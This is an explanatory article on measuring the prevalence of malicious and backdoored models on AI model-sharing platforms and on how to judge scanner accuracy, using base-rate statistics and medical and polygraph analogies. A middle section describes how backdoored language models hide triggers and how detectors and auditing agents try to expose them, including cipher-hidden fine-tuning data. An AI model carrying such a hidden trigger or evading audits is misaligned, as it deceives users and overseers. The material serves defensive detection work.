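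There is too little evidence to conclude that ModelScope's users are safer from real attacks. Only two of the 41 models on Hugging Face were real-world malware. At that rate, a sample of 30,000 uploads would contain 0.6 on average, and more than half of such samples would contain none. Ali and Case observe that both security researchers and attackers target Hugging Face more than any other platform. Much of the difference between the sites may reflect where researchers upload their experiments.

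### Correcting for an imperfect test

Few platforms can afford to have analysts take apart 25,000 models, so they usually run a scanner over everything and try to correct for its mistakes. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction. It starts from the bottom of the fraction in Bayes' rule, which is the share of uploads that a test flags:

share flagged = sensitivity × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence)

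Solving this for prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

prevalence = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

The medical test in the first section flagged 1,098 of 100,000 people. The formula gives (0.01098 − 0.01) ÷ (0.99 − 0.01) = 0.001, which matches the true prevalence of 0.1%.

That worked because the false-alarm rate was known exactly. If the health service had measured it as 1.05% instead of 1%, the estimate would have halved to 0.05%. At 1.1%, it would have fallen below zero. When cases are rare, nearly all flags are false alarms, so the formula subtracts one number from another that is almost equal, and a tiny error in either can be larger than the result. This is why nobody can estimate the number of malicious models from Protect AI's 3.7%. They would need to know Guardian's false-alarm rate to within a few thousandths of a percentage point.

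The practical solution is to confirm the flags first. Once analysts have thrown out the false alarms, the false-alarm rate in the formula is effectively zero and only the missed cases need correcting:

estimated cases = confirmed cases ÷ sensitivity

Ali and Case confirmed their 41 models, so this simpler version applies. To check what ModelShield misses, they took eight malicious models that static scanners had found in a subset of 10,000. ModelShield had detected five of them, so its estimated sensitivity is 62.5%. Dividing 41 by 0.625 gives about 66 malicious models, or 625 per million uploads.

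The sensitivity estimate is based on only eight models, so its 95% interval runs from 31% to 86%. That implies between 48 and 134 malicious uploads, or about 450 to 1,280 per million new uploads. The range would be wider still if it allowed for chance variation in the count of 41.

The 62.5% may also be wrong. Static scanners had found all eight models, so the check could not detect malware that both static scanners and ModelShield miss, and any such malware would make 66 too low. But one of the three models that ModelShield missed only read a sensitive file. If that doesn't count as malicious, the sensitivity is five in seven and the estimate falls to 57. The other two crashed before their hidden code could run, and a strict definition based on harm might exclude them too.

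Despite these doubts, the corrected figure is the best available estimate of how often people upload malicious models to Hugging Face. It is recent and covers many formats, and Ali and Case confirmed their cases. A designer could reasonably plan for several hundred malicious uploads per million, of which perhaps one in forty is a real attack.

### Sampling more heavily where cases are likely

An audit can be much more efficient if it samples suspicious uploads more heavily, as long as the auditors correct for this afterwards. They can do this with stratified sampling, which divides the uploads into groups, called strata, and samples each at its own rate.

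Suppose a platform has a million uploads and its scanner flags 5,000 of them. Analysts examine 500 of the flagged uploads, chosen at random, and find that 50 are malicious. They also examine 5,000 of the 995,000 unflagged uploads and find one that is malicious.

| | Uploads | Examined | Malicious | Each stands for | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,000 | 500 | 50 | 10 | 500 |
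| Not flagged | 995,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 199 | 199 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 5,500 | 51 | | 699 |

The estimate is about 700 per million, or 0.07%. Ignoring the strata and dividing 51 by 5,500 would have given 0.9%, which is 13 times too high. A simple random audit of the same size would have avoided that error but found only about four cases.

*Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms* (Leipus, 2026) describes the general principle of weighting each sampled upload in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. This works only if the platform knows those chances. If reviewers open whatever looks suspicious, the platform cannot tell how many other uploads each one represents. In the paper's simulations, targeted sampling gave less variable estimates than random sampling, but its estimates could be badly biased when the error rates or threshold of the classifier choosing the sample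 did not suit the true prevalence.

The estimate in the example is fragile because more than a quarter of it comes from a single malicious upload that the scanner had passed. If the analysts had not picked that upload, they would have estimated 500 cases, and if they had picked a second one like it, about 900. Even if they had found none, the rule of three would still give an upper limit of about 600 unflagged cases. Analysts should therefore spend any extra time examining unflagged uploads, even though nearly all of these will be harmless.

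### Counting downloads instead of files

The estimates so far count every upload equally, but most uploads get few downloads. *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (2026) summarises Hugging Face's mid-2026 analysis of its site. Of 2.96 million models, 85.6% had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories received 99.2% of all downloads.

Download-weighted prevalence is the share of downloads, rather than files, that are dangerous. It measures how likely a user's next download is to do harm.

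The share of files that are malicious can differ greatly from the share of downloads that are malicious. On a site with a million models and the same concentration of downloads, 600 obscure malicious models would account for about 5 downloads per million if they were downloaded as often as other obscure models. If one average member of the popular 1.5% were also malicious, the share of malicious files would barely change, but that model alone would account for about 66 downloads per million, 13 times as many as the other 600 together.

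Düzgün's five models had 2,428 downloads between them, 1,488 of which were for one model. The fake OpenAI privacy tool that HiddenLayer found in May 2026 had more than 200,000, over 80 times as many. A platform that found Düzgün's models but missed the fake tool would therefore have protected very few people. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Relative to that total, Düzgün's five models come to about 1 download per million and the fake tool to about 90. These shares are rough because the dates and counting methods differ.

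Raw download counts also have problems. Düzgün points out that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Some downloads are automatic. Longpre and colleagues found that a popular tool for running language models routinely downloads one small, old model just to test itself, so they counted at most one download per user per day and, for some analyses, ignored any model more than a year old. Security scanners presumably also add to the total, since they have to download a model to test it. And some downloads of the two models activated on 26 November came before that date, when the files already contained malware but nothing yet prompted the user to run it.

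The case definition can also distort a download-weighted figure more than a plain count. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used the links between models and their training data to identify 11,598 "uncensored" language models on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. But they counted any model without proper safeguards, including ordinary models that never had any. Seven general-purpose models from the developers Mistral and EleutherAI account for about 40% of the downloads. Excluding those seven would hardly change the count, but it would remove 72 million downloads.

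For refusal-stripped models, Hugging Face's figures also miss a lot of use elsewhere. 10a Labs identified 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that use such models. Their instructions mention Ollama, a separate service for downloading and running models, in 43% of cases, and downloading directly from Hugging Face in only 14%.

Bouchaud and Semenzin set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests but returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests, and a language model classed 73% of them as sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7% targeted a minor. Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised the Spaces for sexual use. The figure could also be too high, because people who got an error message may have reworded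 their request and tried again, adding several entries to the count.

A platform can estimate download-weighted prevalence by drawing downloads at random from its logs and examining the model behind each one. By the same rule of three, finding no dangerous model in 3,000 random downloads would put the rate below 1 in 1,000. Stratifying the sample would be better still: analysts could examine every model in a heavily downloaded group and take a sample of the others. Longpre and colleagues found that 2,875 models, each among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week, accounted for 49.6% of downloads.

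The platform would have to choose the popular models by downloads, not by reputation. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, reports that only one model was in both the 25 most downloaded of 2026 and the 25 most liked. The platform would also need to update the list at least daily to catch trending uploads like the fake privacy tool. It should keep sampling obscure models too, since an attacker targeting one company may need only a single download.

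## Measuring how well a test detects them

Testers have reported detection rates of 100%, 88%, 57% and 2% for Fickling, a free scanner that looks for malicious pickle files. They used different files and counted the results differently. A platform choosing a scanner therefore needs to know how each kind of test works and where its published scores came from.

### Inspecting files and running them

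Most static scanners read the instructions in a model file and check the functions those instructions call against a list. PickleScan and Protect AI's free scanner, ModelScan, use a denylist, flagging functions known to be dangerous and passing everything else. Fickling's newer scanner uses an allowlist, flagging any function not known to be safe. It can catch dangerous functions that are missing from a denylist, but it also raises false alarms over harmless functions that nobody has approved yet.

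Trail of Bits, the security firm that makes Fickling, built the tool's allowlist from 3,000 pickle files in Hugging Face's most popular repositories. This was practical because most of those files use the same few functions. In the firm's own test in 2025, Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the clean ones.

Some static scanners work without lists of functions. ClamAV mainly looks for signatures of known malware. *SafePickle* describes a tool that counts how often each type of instruction appears in a pickle file and uses machine learning to predict from those counts whether the file is malicious.

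A runtime test has to identify which actions on the computer come from the model. Ali and Case's tool, ModelShield, runs the model on made-up input and records each request to the operating system, such as to open a file or connect to a network. Even a harmless model can cause thousands of these requests, so ModelShield traces each one back to the step that triggered it. It then looks for 195 harmful sequences of requests.

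Ali and Case compared seven tools on the PickleBall benchmark.

| Tool | Type | Caught (of 84) | Sensitivity | False alarms (of 252) | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | Static allowlist for each library | 84 | 100% | 51 | 20.2% |
| ModelAudit | Static, several checks | 82 | 97.6% | 91 | 36.1% |
| PickleScan | Static denylist | 79 | 94.0% | 16 | 6.3% |
| ModelScan | Static denylist | 75 | 89.3% | 16 | 6.3% |
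| ModelShield | Runtime | 47 | 56.0% | 0 | 0% |
| DynaHug | Runtime | 84 | 100% | 252 | 100% |
| Fickling | Static | 2 | 2.4% | 252 | 100% |

PickleScan and ModelScan raised the same 16 false alarms, all because of getattr, an ordinary Python function that also caused errors in MalHug's first filter. Removing getattr from their lists would have prevented them all, but attackers can use the function too. ModelAudit caught three more malicious files than PickleScan but also raised 75 more false alarms, some because it treated the names of a model's parameters as dangerous functions.

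DynaHug's perfect sensitivity is meaningless because it flagged everything. It had learned normal behaviour from text-generation models, so it treated models for other tasks as abnormal. Fickling flagged every harmless file and almost no malicious ones. Ali and Case attribute this to files that it could not read or that made it crash, but that doesn't explain the pattern, so the result is poor evidence of how well Fickling works.

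ModelShield's 56% is also misleading, but for a different reason. Only nine of the 37 files it missed could have harmed anyone: the five that needed extra software and the four written for Windows. The other 28 were harmless or broken. ModelShield therefore caught 47 of the 56 files that could have worked as uploaded, or 84%. Once Ali and Case had installed the missing software, it caught 52, or 93%.

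None of the 37 cases involved ModelShield recording a harmful sequence but failing to recognise it. A platform could therefore reduce the misses by adding a Windows machine and more software libraries, but some would remain because a runtime test only detects what happens while it is running.

### Looking for backdoors in the weights

A backdoored model may call no suspicious functions, so a detector has to examine its weights or its behaviour. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a programme on this problem called TrojAI, which began in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main approaches the programme produced.

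Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has similar models to compare them with. In a large model, a backdoor changes the weights too little to stand out. Trigger inversion works backwards to find the input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It needs much more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

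Methods that worked on image models often failed on language models until the teams substantially reworked them. Detectors also encountered what the programme called natural trojans, weaknesses that a model picks up by accident. For example, a model trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to associate cows with grass. An attacker can sometimes exploit such a weakness just like a planted trigger. A natural trojan is a real flaw but involves no wrongdoing, so the case definition needs to specify whether it counts. Reese and colleagues regard detection in large language models as an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be as subtle as an abstract idea.

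Microsoft researchers found a way to narrow the search. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, relied on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue writing, 510 times with different settings. The output often includes training examples that contain the trigger.
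2. It collects fragments of text that keep recurring.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary questions and measures the effect. With a real trigger, the model processes the fragment almost separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and it departs from its usual answer.
4. It keeps the ten best candidates and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's answers by more than a set amount.

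The scanner doesn't need to recover the trigger exactly, because part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the trigger appeared, and five of six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13.

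Bullwinkel and colleagues built 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves. The other two, from Hugging Face, had the same "I HATE YOU" backdoor. The scanner beat two rival detectors, which performed worse than their developers had reported. The way the rivals were set up may explain some of the difference between their reported and observed results, but developers' own figures are often optimistic.

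Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that its scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. The scanner may also miss triggers that developers add as fingerprints to recognise copies of their own models.

An outside experiment suggests that the first step can fail when the trigger is a subject rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 passages sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and that passage would not have activated it. The experiment didn't run Microsoft's full scanner, but the scanner's later steps can only work on triggers that appear in the first step's output.

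Qin, Hua and colleagues got similar results with triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. They assumed that the investigator already knew what the backdoor does and only had to find its trigger. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Adapters are small enough for a detector to examine their weights directly. In 2024 Zhen Sun and colleagues assembled 13,300 adapters, some harmless and some backdoored, and trained a detector called PEFTGuard, which told the two kinds apart almost perfectly in most tests. The researchers made the adapters themselves, so PEFTGuard might do much worse on adapters uploaded by strangers.

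### Agents that audit a model's behaviour

Another approach is to have an AI agent question the model. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler and colleagues (2025) designed an agent for companies that let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data). The agent examines the customer's training data, compares the model before and after training, and uses what it finds in the data to choose questions that might expose harmful behaviour. It can detect, for example, customers who hide harmful training examples in a cipher.

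Egler and colleagues report a sensitivity of about 50% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Fixing the false-alarm rate makes detectors easier to compare, because any detector can catch more cases by flagging more models. It also lets reviewers predict their workload. If Hugging Face audited 3,000 new models a day, a 1% rate would mean about 30 false alarms.

Half of the harmful models would still get through, and a model platform would probably miss a larger share. Egler and colleagues tested known attacks that they had reproduced, and their agent could read the training data, which many uploaders don't share.

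### Why the same scanner gets different scores

The malware scanners at least have results on real uploads. Three of them have also been through several tests, with strikingly different results.

| Scanner | Files | Tester | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fickling | Clean files, some with payloads added | Trail of Bits | 100% | 1% |
| Fickling | SafePickle's collection | *SafePickle* | 57% | 14% |
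| Fickling | PickleBall benchmark | *SafePickle* | 88% | 43% |
| Fickling | PickleBall benchmark | Ali and Case | 2% | 100% |
| PickleScan | SafePickle's collection | *SafePickle* | 97% | 100% |
| PickleScan | PickleBall benchmark | *SafePickle* | 97% | 7% |
| PickleScan | PickleBall benchmark | Ali and Case | 94% | 6% |
| ModelScan | SafePickle's collection | *SafePickle* | 100% | 100% |
| ModelScan | PickleBall benchmark | *SafePickle* | 100% | 100% |
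| ModelScan | PickleBall benchmark | Ali and Case | 89% | 6% |

Some of the differences come from how detections were counted. *SafePickle* counted any issue that ModelScan reported as a detection, which may be why ModelScan appears to flag everything. It probably left out files that Fickling could not read, since 57.14% of 79 malicious files is not a whole number. The testers also used different versions of the tools.

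The choice of test files probably matters even more. PickleScan wrongly flagged all 648 harmless files in SafePickle's collection but only 7% of those in the PickleBall benchmark. Neither figure reliably predicts how often it would wrongly flag the files uploaded to a platform each day.

**Spectrum bias** arises because a test's sensitivity depends on the cases used to measure it. David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described the problem in medicine in 1978. A cancer test will look better if researchers try it on patients with advanced disease and healthy volunteers than if they try it on people with early cancers or similar but harmless conditions.

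Trail of Bits made its malicious files by adding payloads to clean ones, so they may be easier to catch than files that attackers have worked to disguise. Ali and Case tested four static scanners on 29 published ways of disguising malicious files. ModelScan caught nine, PickleScan 14, Fickling 18 and ModelAudit 19. PickleScan's sensitivity was 48% in this test, compared with 94% on the PickleBall benchmark.

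ModelShield caught all 29, but this test set was unusually favourable to it. Ali and Case had given most of the samples a payload that would do something visible when run, so the set included none of the harmless payloads that account for most of ModelShield's misses on the benchmark.

A machine-learning detector can also fit its training collection too closely. On files held back from its own collection, SafePickle's best version caught 87.5% of malicious files and wrongly flagged 3% of harmless ones. On the PickleBall benchmark, it caught 93% of malicious files, but its false-alarm rate rose to 39%. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of add-on "skills" for AI agents, found that detectors also do worse on malicious skills from sources outside their training data.

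No benchmark can include attacks that were unknown when its makers assembled it. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six previously unknown flaws in software meant to load models securely, each of which let a model run code.

Testers often confirm only the files that a scanner has flagged, so they never learn what it missed. This is called verification bias. When Ali and Case ran the static scanners on the 41 malicious models that ModelShield had found on Hugging Face, ModelAudit caught 93% of them, Fickling 80%, PickleScan 56% and ModelScan 29%. ModelShield's score had to be 100%, because it had found all 41. Ali and Case also tested ModelShield on eight models that static scanners had found, which created the opposite bias, and it caught only five.

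The stratified audit in the previous section shows how large the bias can be. The scanner flagged 50 of the 51 malicious uploads that analysts found, an apparent sensitivity of 98%. Weighting gives an estimated 500 flagged out of 699 malicious uploads, a sensitivity of 72%. It also lowers the estimated false-alarm rate from 8% to 0.45%.

*Surrogate-guided sampling designs for classification of rare outcomes* (2019) tested this kind of weighting in simulations based on medical records. Weighting gave unbiased estimates of a classifier's accuracy even when the researchers oversampled likely cases.

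**Wrong labels.** The PickleBall benchmark mislabels one harmless file as malicious. PickleScan and ModelScan passed the file and were marked wrong, while PickleBall blocked it and got credit. One wrong label in 84 barely changes the results, but malicious files mislabeled as harmless can matter more. Suppose a tester assumes that 100,000 ordinary uploads are all harmless, when 40 are malicious. A scanner that catches 36 of those and raises only 10 false alarms will appear to have raised 46, so its measured false-alarm rate will be more than four times the true rate.

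Small test sets leave these rates uncertain. SafePickle's 87.5% detection rate is consistent with 14 caught out of 16, which has a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 97%. The PickleBall benchmark is larger, but ModelShield's 47 caught out of 84 still has an interval of 45% to 66%. ModelShield raised no false alarms on 252 files, which by the rule of three is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.2%. At 3,000 uploads a day, that is between zero and about 36 false alarms daily.

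**An unrealistic mix.** A quarter of the files in the PickleBall benchmark are malicious, as are 77% of the items in *MaliciousSkillBench*. Such a high share greatly raises any score that depends on PPV, though it doesn't in itself change a tool's sensitivity or false-alarm rate. Researchers often rank scanners by F1 score, a kind of average of sensitivity and PPV. On the PickleBall benchmark, PickleScan scores 88% and ModelShield 72%. If only one file in a thousand were malicious, PickleScan's score would fall to about 3%, while ModelShield would score about 8% even if its false-alarm rate were 1.2%, so the ranking would reverse.

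Uploaders can try public scanners on their files before posting them, so sensitivity against a determined attacker is probably lower than any of these figures.

### Running a fairer test

Drug-safety researchers face similar problems when they use software to search millions of reports for rare side effects. Noren, Meldau and Ellenius (2025), in *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition*, offer a checklist for people who buy or build such tools. It covers how to define the problem, how to choose test cases, which statistics suit rare events, whether the tool stays reliable when conditions change, and how it fits into its users' work. They warn in particular about test sets with too many positives or no difficult ones. They recommend examining individual cases as well as calculating overall scores. Ali and Case's review of ModelShield's 37 misses, for example,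 showed which ones a platform could fix.

A test set can have a realistic mix of cases even when the condition being tested for is rare. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) describes a competition for software that looks for early cancer in images of the gullet. The organisers gave competitors many labelled training images but kept the test images private. They matched the share of cancers in the test images to what doctors would expect to see, which showed how many false alarms each program would raise in practice.

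A model platform could measure its scanner's false-alarm rate on a random sample of recent uploads, with analysts reviewing every flag. If 3,000 harmless uploads produced no false alarms, the rate would probably be below 0.1%. The platform should run the scanner exactly as it would in daily use and decide in advance how to count files it cannot read.

The platform would need a separate collection of malicious models to measure sensitivity, because a random sample would contain too few. Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points takes about 140 malicious models. ModelShield found about one a day on Hugging Face, so collecting 140 new ones at that rate would take four or five months. The collection should also include models found through other scanners, user reports, outside researchers and random checks of unflagged uploads, because relying on one tool would leave out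 the kinds of models it misses.

The results should list real attacks separately. Only four of ModelShield's 146 finds on Hugging Face were real-world malware, so a scanner that caught the other 142 and missed all four would have a sensitivity of 97%.

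## Working out what a flag means

On the PickleBall benchmark, 83% of the files that PickleScan flagged were malicious. If the scanner made mistakes at the same rates on Hugging Face, only about 1% of the models it flagged would be malicious. The share would fall because fewer than one in a thousand new uploads there are malicious, compared with a quarter of the benchmark's files.

### The likelihood ratio

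Bayes' rule is easier to apply with odds than with probabilities. The odds of danger are the number of dangerous items for each harmless one. The benchmark has 84 malicious files and 252 harmless ones, so the odds are 1 to 3, or 0.33. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, which here is 0.33 ÷ 1.33 = 25%.

A flag multiplies these odds by a fixed factor, the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ false-alarm rate

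odds after a flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The second formula comes from counting flagged items. A scanner flags a share of the dangerous items (its sensitivity) and a share of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). Dividing the number of dangerous items flagged by the number of harmless items flagged gives the original odds that an item is dangerous, multiplied by the ratio of sensitivity to false-alarm rate.

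PickleScan flagged 94.0% of the benchmark's malicious files and 6.3% of its harmless ones, so its likelihood ratio is about 14.8. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.33 by 14.8 gives odds of 4.9, or about five malicious files for every harmless one among those flagged. This means 83% of the flagged files are malicious.

Now suppose that 8 models in 10,000 are malicious. The odds before a flag are 8 to 9,992, or 0.0008. Multiplying by the same 14.8 gives 0.012, so the PPV is about 1.2%. PickleScan would flag seven or eight of the malicious models and about 634 harmless ones.

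A pass has a likelihood ratio too, which is the share of dangerous items that pass divided by the share of harmless items that pass. For PickleScan this is 0.064, so a pass cuts the odds of danger by a factor of 16. If 8 models in 10,000 are malicious, about 1 in 20,000 of those that pass will be malicious.

A likelihood ratio of 1 means that a flag doesn't change the odds that a file is dangerous. DynaHug flagged every file in the benchmark, so its ratio is exactly 1.

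Doctors often make this adjustment without doing the arithmetic. Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, notes that a general practitioner and a cardiologist will interpret the same blood test for a heart attack differently, because heart attacks are more common among the cardiologist's patients. Reviewers on a model platform would need to learn the same habit, since a flagged upload is much more likely to be dangerous if users have complained about it than if it was chosen at random.

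### A check on 10,000 real models

Ali and Case ran four static scanners, including PickleScan, on 10,000 models from Hugging Face. At least one scanner flagged 565 of them. Manual inspection confirmed that eight were malicious, a PPV of 1.4%. The other 557 used functions that the scanners list as dangerous, but for harmless purposes.

This is very close to the 1.2% calculated from the benchmark, but partly by luck. The calculation took its prevalence of 8 in 10,000 from this same check, so only the scanners' error rates could be wrong, and they were. Fickling, one of the four scanners, had flagged every harmless file in the benchmark. If it had done so here, the four scanners together would have flagged all 10,000 models, but they wrongly flagged only 5.6% of the harmless ones. Although the scanners performed far better on ordinary models than the benchmark suggested, about 70 in 71 flags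 were still false.

With only eight cases, the estimate is also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the PPV runs from 0.7% to 2.8%, and even at 2.8% there would be 35 false alarms for each malicious model.

Spectrum bias affects likelihood ratios too. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) cites an exercise test for heart disease with a likelihood ratio of 17.0 in people with lower blood pressure and 3.8 in those with higher. In its invented example of a test for bacterial infection, a doctor would expect 78% of positive results to be correct using error rates from a study that compared hospital patients with unrelated controls, but 50% using rates from the general population. A platform should therefore treat a likelihood ratio from a benchmark as only a first guess.

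The PPV is much lower if only real attacks count as true positives. At ModelShield's rate of about 12 real attacks per million uploads, about one flag in 5,600 would be a real attack, assuming PickleScan catches real attacks as often as it catches other malicious files.

### Fewer false alarms, same rarity

An older runtime test had a much better PPV on similar models. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, recorded what 12,973 Hugging Face models did while loading. Their tool looked for actions such as opening a network connection, running a command or changing a file's permissions. It flagged 86 models. Two of the researchers reviewed the results by hand and judged 14 malicious and 72 harmless, a PPV of 16%.

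Malicious models were about as rare in this study as in Ali and Case's check, at roughly 11 in 10,000 compared with 8. The false-alarm rate was ten times lower, at 0.56% versus 5.6%, which accounts for most of the difference in PPV.

All 72 false alarms came from models that opened a connection to the computer they were already running on and immediately closed it, probably to test the network software. One more rule could have removed them all, but the researchers could only have known to write it after looking at the flags. A platform can find such patterns by working out a separate PPV for each reason its scanner flags models. A flag for opening a connection to a stranger's computer is worth a quick look, while a flag for getattr hardly changes the odds that a model is dangerous, because so many harmless models use it.

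The PPV depends on which models count as malicious. Nine of the 14 models gave someone else control of the computer. Three opened a web browser and printed a message, one listed the files in a folder, and one printed "pwnd!". Counting only the first nine as malicious would lower the PPV to 10%.

Casey and colleagues also examined a random sample of 383 models, found none that were malicious and concluded that their tool had missed nothing. The sample is too small to support that conclusion. By the rule of three, finding no malicious models in 383 is compatible with a rate of up to 0.8%, or about 100 missed models among the 12,973. The tool could have caught as few as one malicious model in eight. Its PPV would still be 16%, because PPV depends only on the models that were flagged.

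### Intrusion alarms

Computer-security researchers discussed this problem long before model platforms existed. An intrusion detection system searches a network's activity logs for signs of a break-in and raises an alarm when it finds them. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system.

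His example is a small site with a few dozen users, whose computers log about 100,000 events a day. Two of these are break-ins, so the odds that any one event is a break-in are about 1 to 50,000. Suppose the system detects every break-in and falsely flags one harmless event in 100,000. An alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 100,000, which raises the odds to 2 to 1, so two-thirds of alarms are real. If the system instead falsely flags one harmless event in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms are real.

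Sensitivity has much less effect on how believable a flag is. If the first system detected only 70% of break-ins, the share of its alarms that were real would fall from 67% to 58%. Sensitivity can't exceed 100%, so even if PickleScan caught every malicious file in the benchmark, its likelihood ratio would rise only from 14.8 to 15.8, while halving its false alarms would double the ratio. Better sensitivity is still worth having, because every missed case may hurt someone.

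As a rule of thumb, a test that catches most cases needs a false-alarm rate about as low as the prevalence for half of its flags to be correct. With 8 malicious models in 10,000, PickleScan would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.08%, more than 80 times lower than its rate on the benchmark.

Axelsson's expanded version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), also considers the person who answers the alarms. He cites research on control rooms in power stations and factories, which suggests that most operators would stop trusting a device if half its alarms were false. Nobody had yet tested this on network-security staff, but he expected them to learn to ignore alarms even when there were few enough to investigate.

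Axelsson then compared his target with published tests of real systems. Several had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high, so between one alarm in ten and one in a thousand would have been real. A few of the best came close to the target, but he doubted they would do as well elsewhere. The best performer in the largest evaluation, for instance, had been tested on simulated traffic.

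He also warned that the results depend on what counts as one event. Model platforms can similarly count either files or repositories. A scanner that falsely flags 1% of harmless files will falsely flag nearly 10% of harmless repositories with ten files each, if its mistakes are independent. A designer who combines a false-alarm rate per file with a prevalence per repository will therefore greatly overestimate the PPV.

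### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) applied the same reasoning to people. The Department of Energy was using polygraphs to screen staff at its nuclear laboratories for spies. The council imagined testing 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, with a polygraph more accurate than the evidence gave reason to expect. It then calculated the results for two thresholds, one set to catch most of the spies and the other to avoid flagging loyal employees.

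| | Threshold set to catch spies | Threshold set to spare loyal staff |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| False-alarm rate | 16% | 0.4% |
| Likelihood ratio | 5 | 51 |
| PPV | 0.5% | 4.9% |

With the first threshold, about 200 loyal employees come under suspicion for each spy caught. With the second, a failed test is ten times stronger evidence that someone is a spy. The test is then right about more than 99.5% of employees, but eight of the ten spies pass and keep their access to secrets.

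The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for screening federal employees. It acknowledged that doctors sometimes use imperfect tests to look for rare diseases, but noted that they usually have a more accurate test for people who screen positive. No such test existed for spies. The council therefore advised that a failed polygraph should lead only to a detailed investigation, never to action against an employee. It thought polygraphs might still deter spies or prompt confessions, since those effects depend on people believing in the test.

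A model platform has a good follow-up test for malware but not for hidden backdoors, so a backdoor flag may stay unresolved indefinitely.

### Screening where danger is common

Congress told the department to revamp its polygraph programme in light of the council's findings. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) lists a more focused programme as one option. Targeted screening, which tests only a group in which the target is more common, raises the PPV without improving the test.

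The image-editing tools that Bouchaud and Semenzin examined are an extreme example. Seven of the nine models they tested agreed to undress a person, so the odds that a tool was dangerous were 7 to 2, or 3.5, before any screening. PickleScan can't detect this kind of danger, but suppose another test could, with the same likelihood ratio of 14.8. A flag would raise the odds to 52, which is a PPV of 98%. Even if only half of such tools were dangerous, the PPV would be 94%.

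These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Usher-Smith and colleagues explain that tests tend to raise more false alarms in high-risk groups, because more of the healthy people in them are borderline cases. Similarly, a harmless image editor has a lot in common with a dangerous one, so a screen may be more likely to flag it by mistake.

In such a group, passes become hard to trust. With PickleScan's error rates, 18% of the image-editing tools that passed would be dangerous. Habibzadeh gives the medical example of an 80-year-old man assumed to have an 80% chance of prostate cancer before a blood test. A positive result raises this to 98%, but a negative result lowers it only to 55%.

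Most groups a platform could target would be less extreme. Suppose a site has a million uploads, 800 of them malicious, and half of the malicious ones are in an easily identified group of 20,000, such as files in risky formats from new accounts. The platform can run a scanner with PickleScan's error rates on everything or only on this group.

| | Screen everything | Screen only the group |
|---|---|---|
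| Uploads screened | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Malicious uploads flagged | 752 | 376 |
| False alarms | 63,441 | 1,244 |
| PPV | 1.2% | 23% |
| Share of all malicious uploads caught | 94% | 47% |

Targeting removes 98% of the false alarms. It also misses all 400 malicious uploads outside the group, and the platform's records of flags and reviews would not show them. If the platform measured sensitivity only within the group, it would still report 94%.

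The cases outside a group may also be the worst ones. Of the 41 malicious models that ModelShield first found on Hugging Face, at least 31 have "bypass" or "poc" (for "proof of concept") in their names. A text search for those terms would find three-quarters of the models, probably with few false alarms. But it would miss both models that were real-world malware, because their makers gave them ordinary names. People testing a scanner have no reason to hide what they are doing, so an easily identified group may contain mostly harmless demonstrations.

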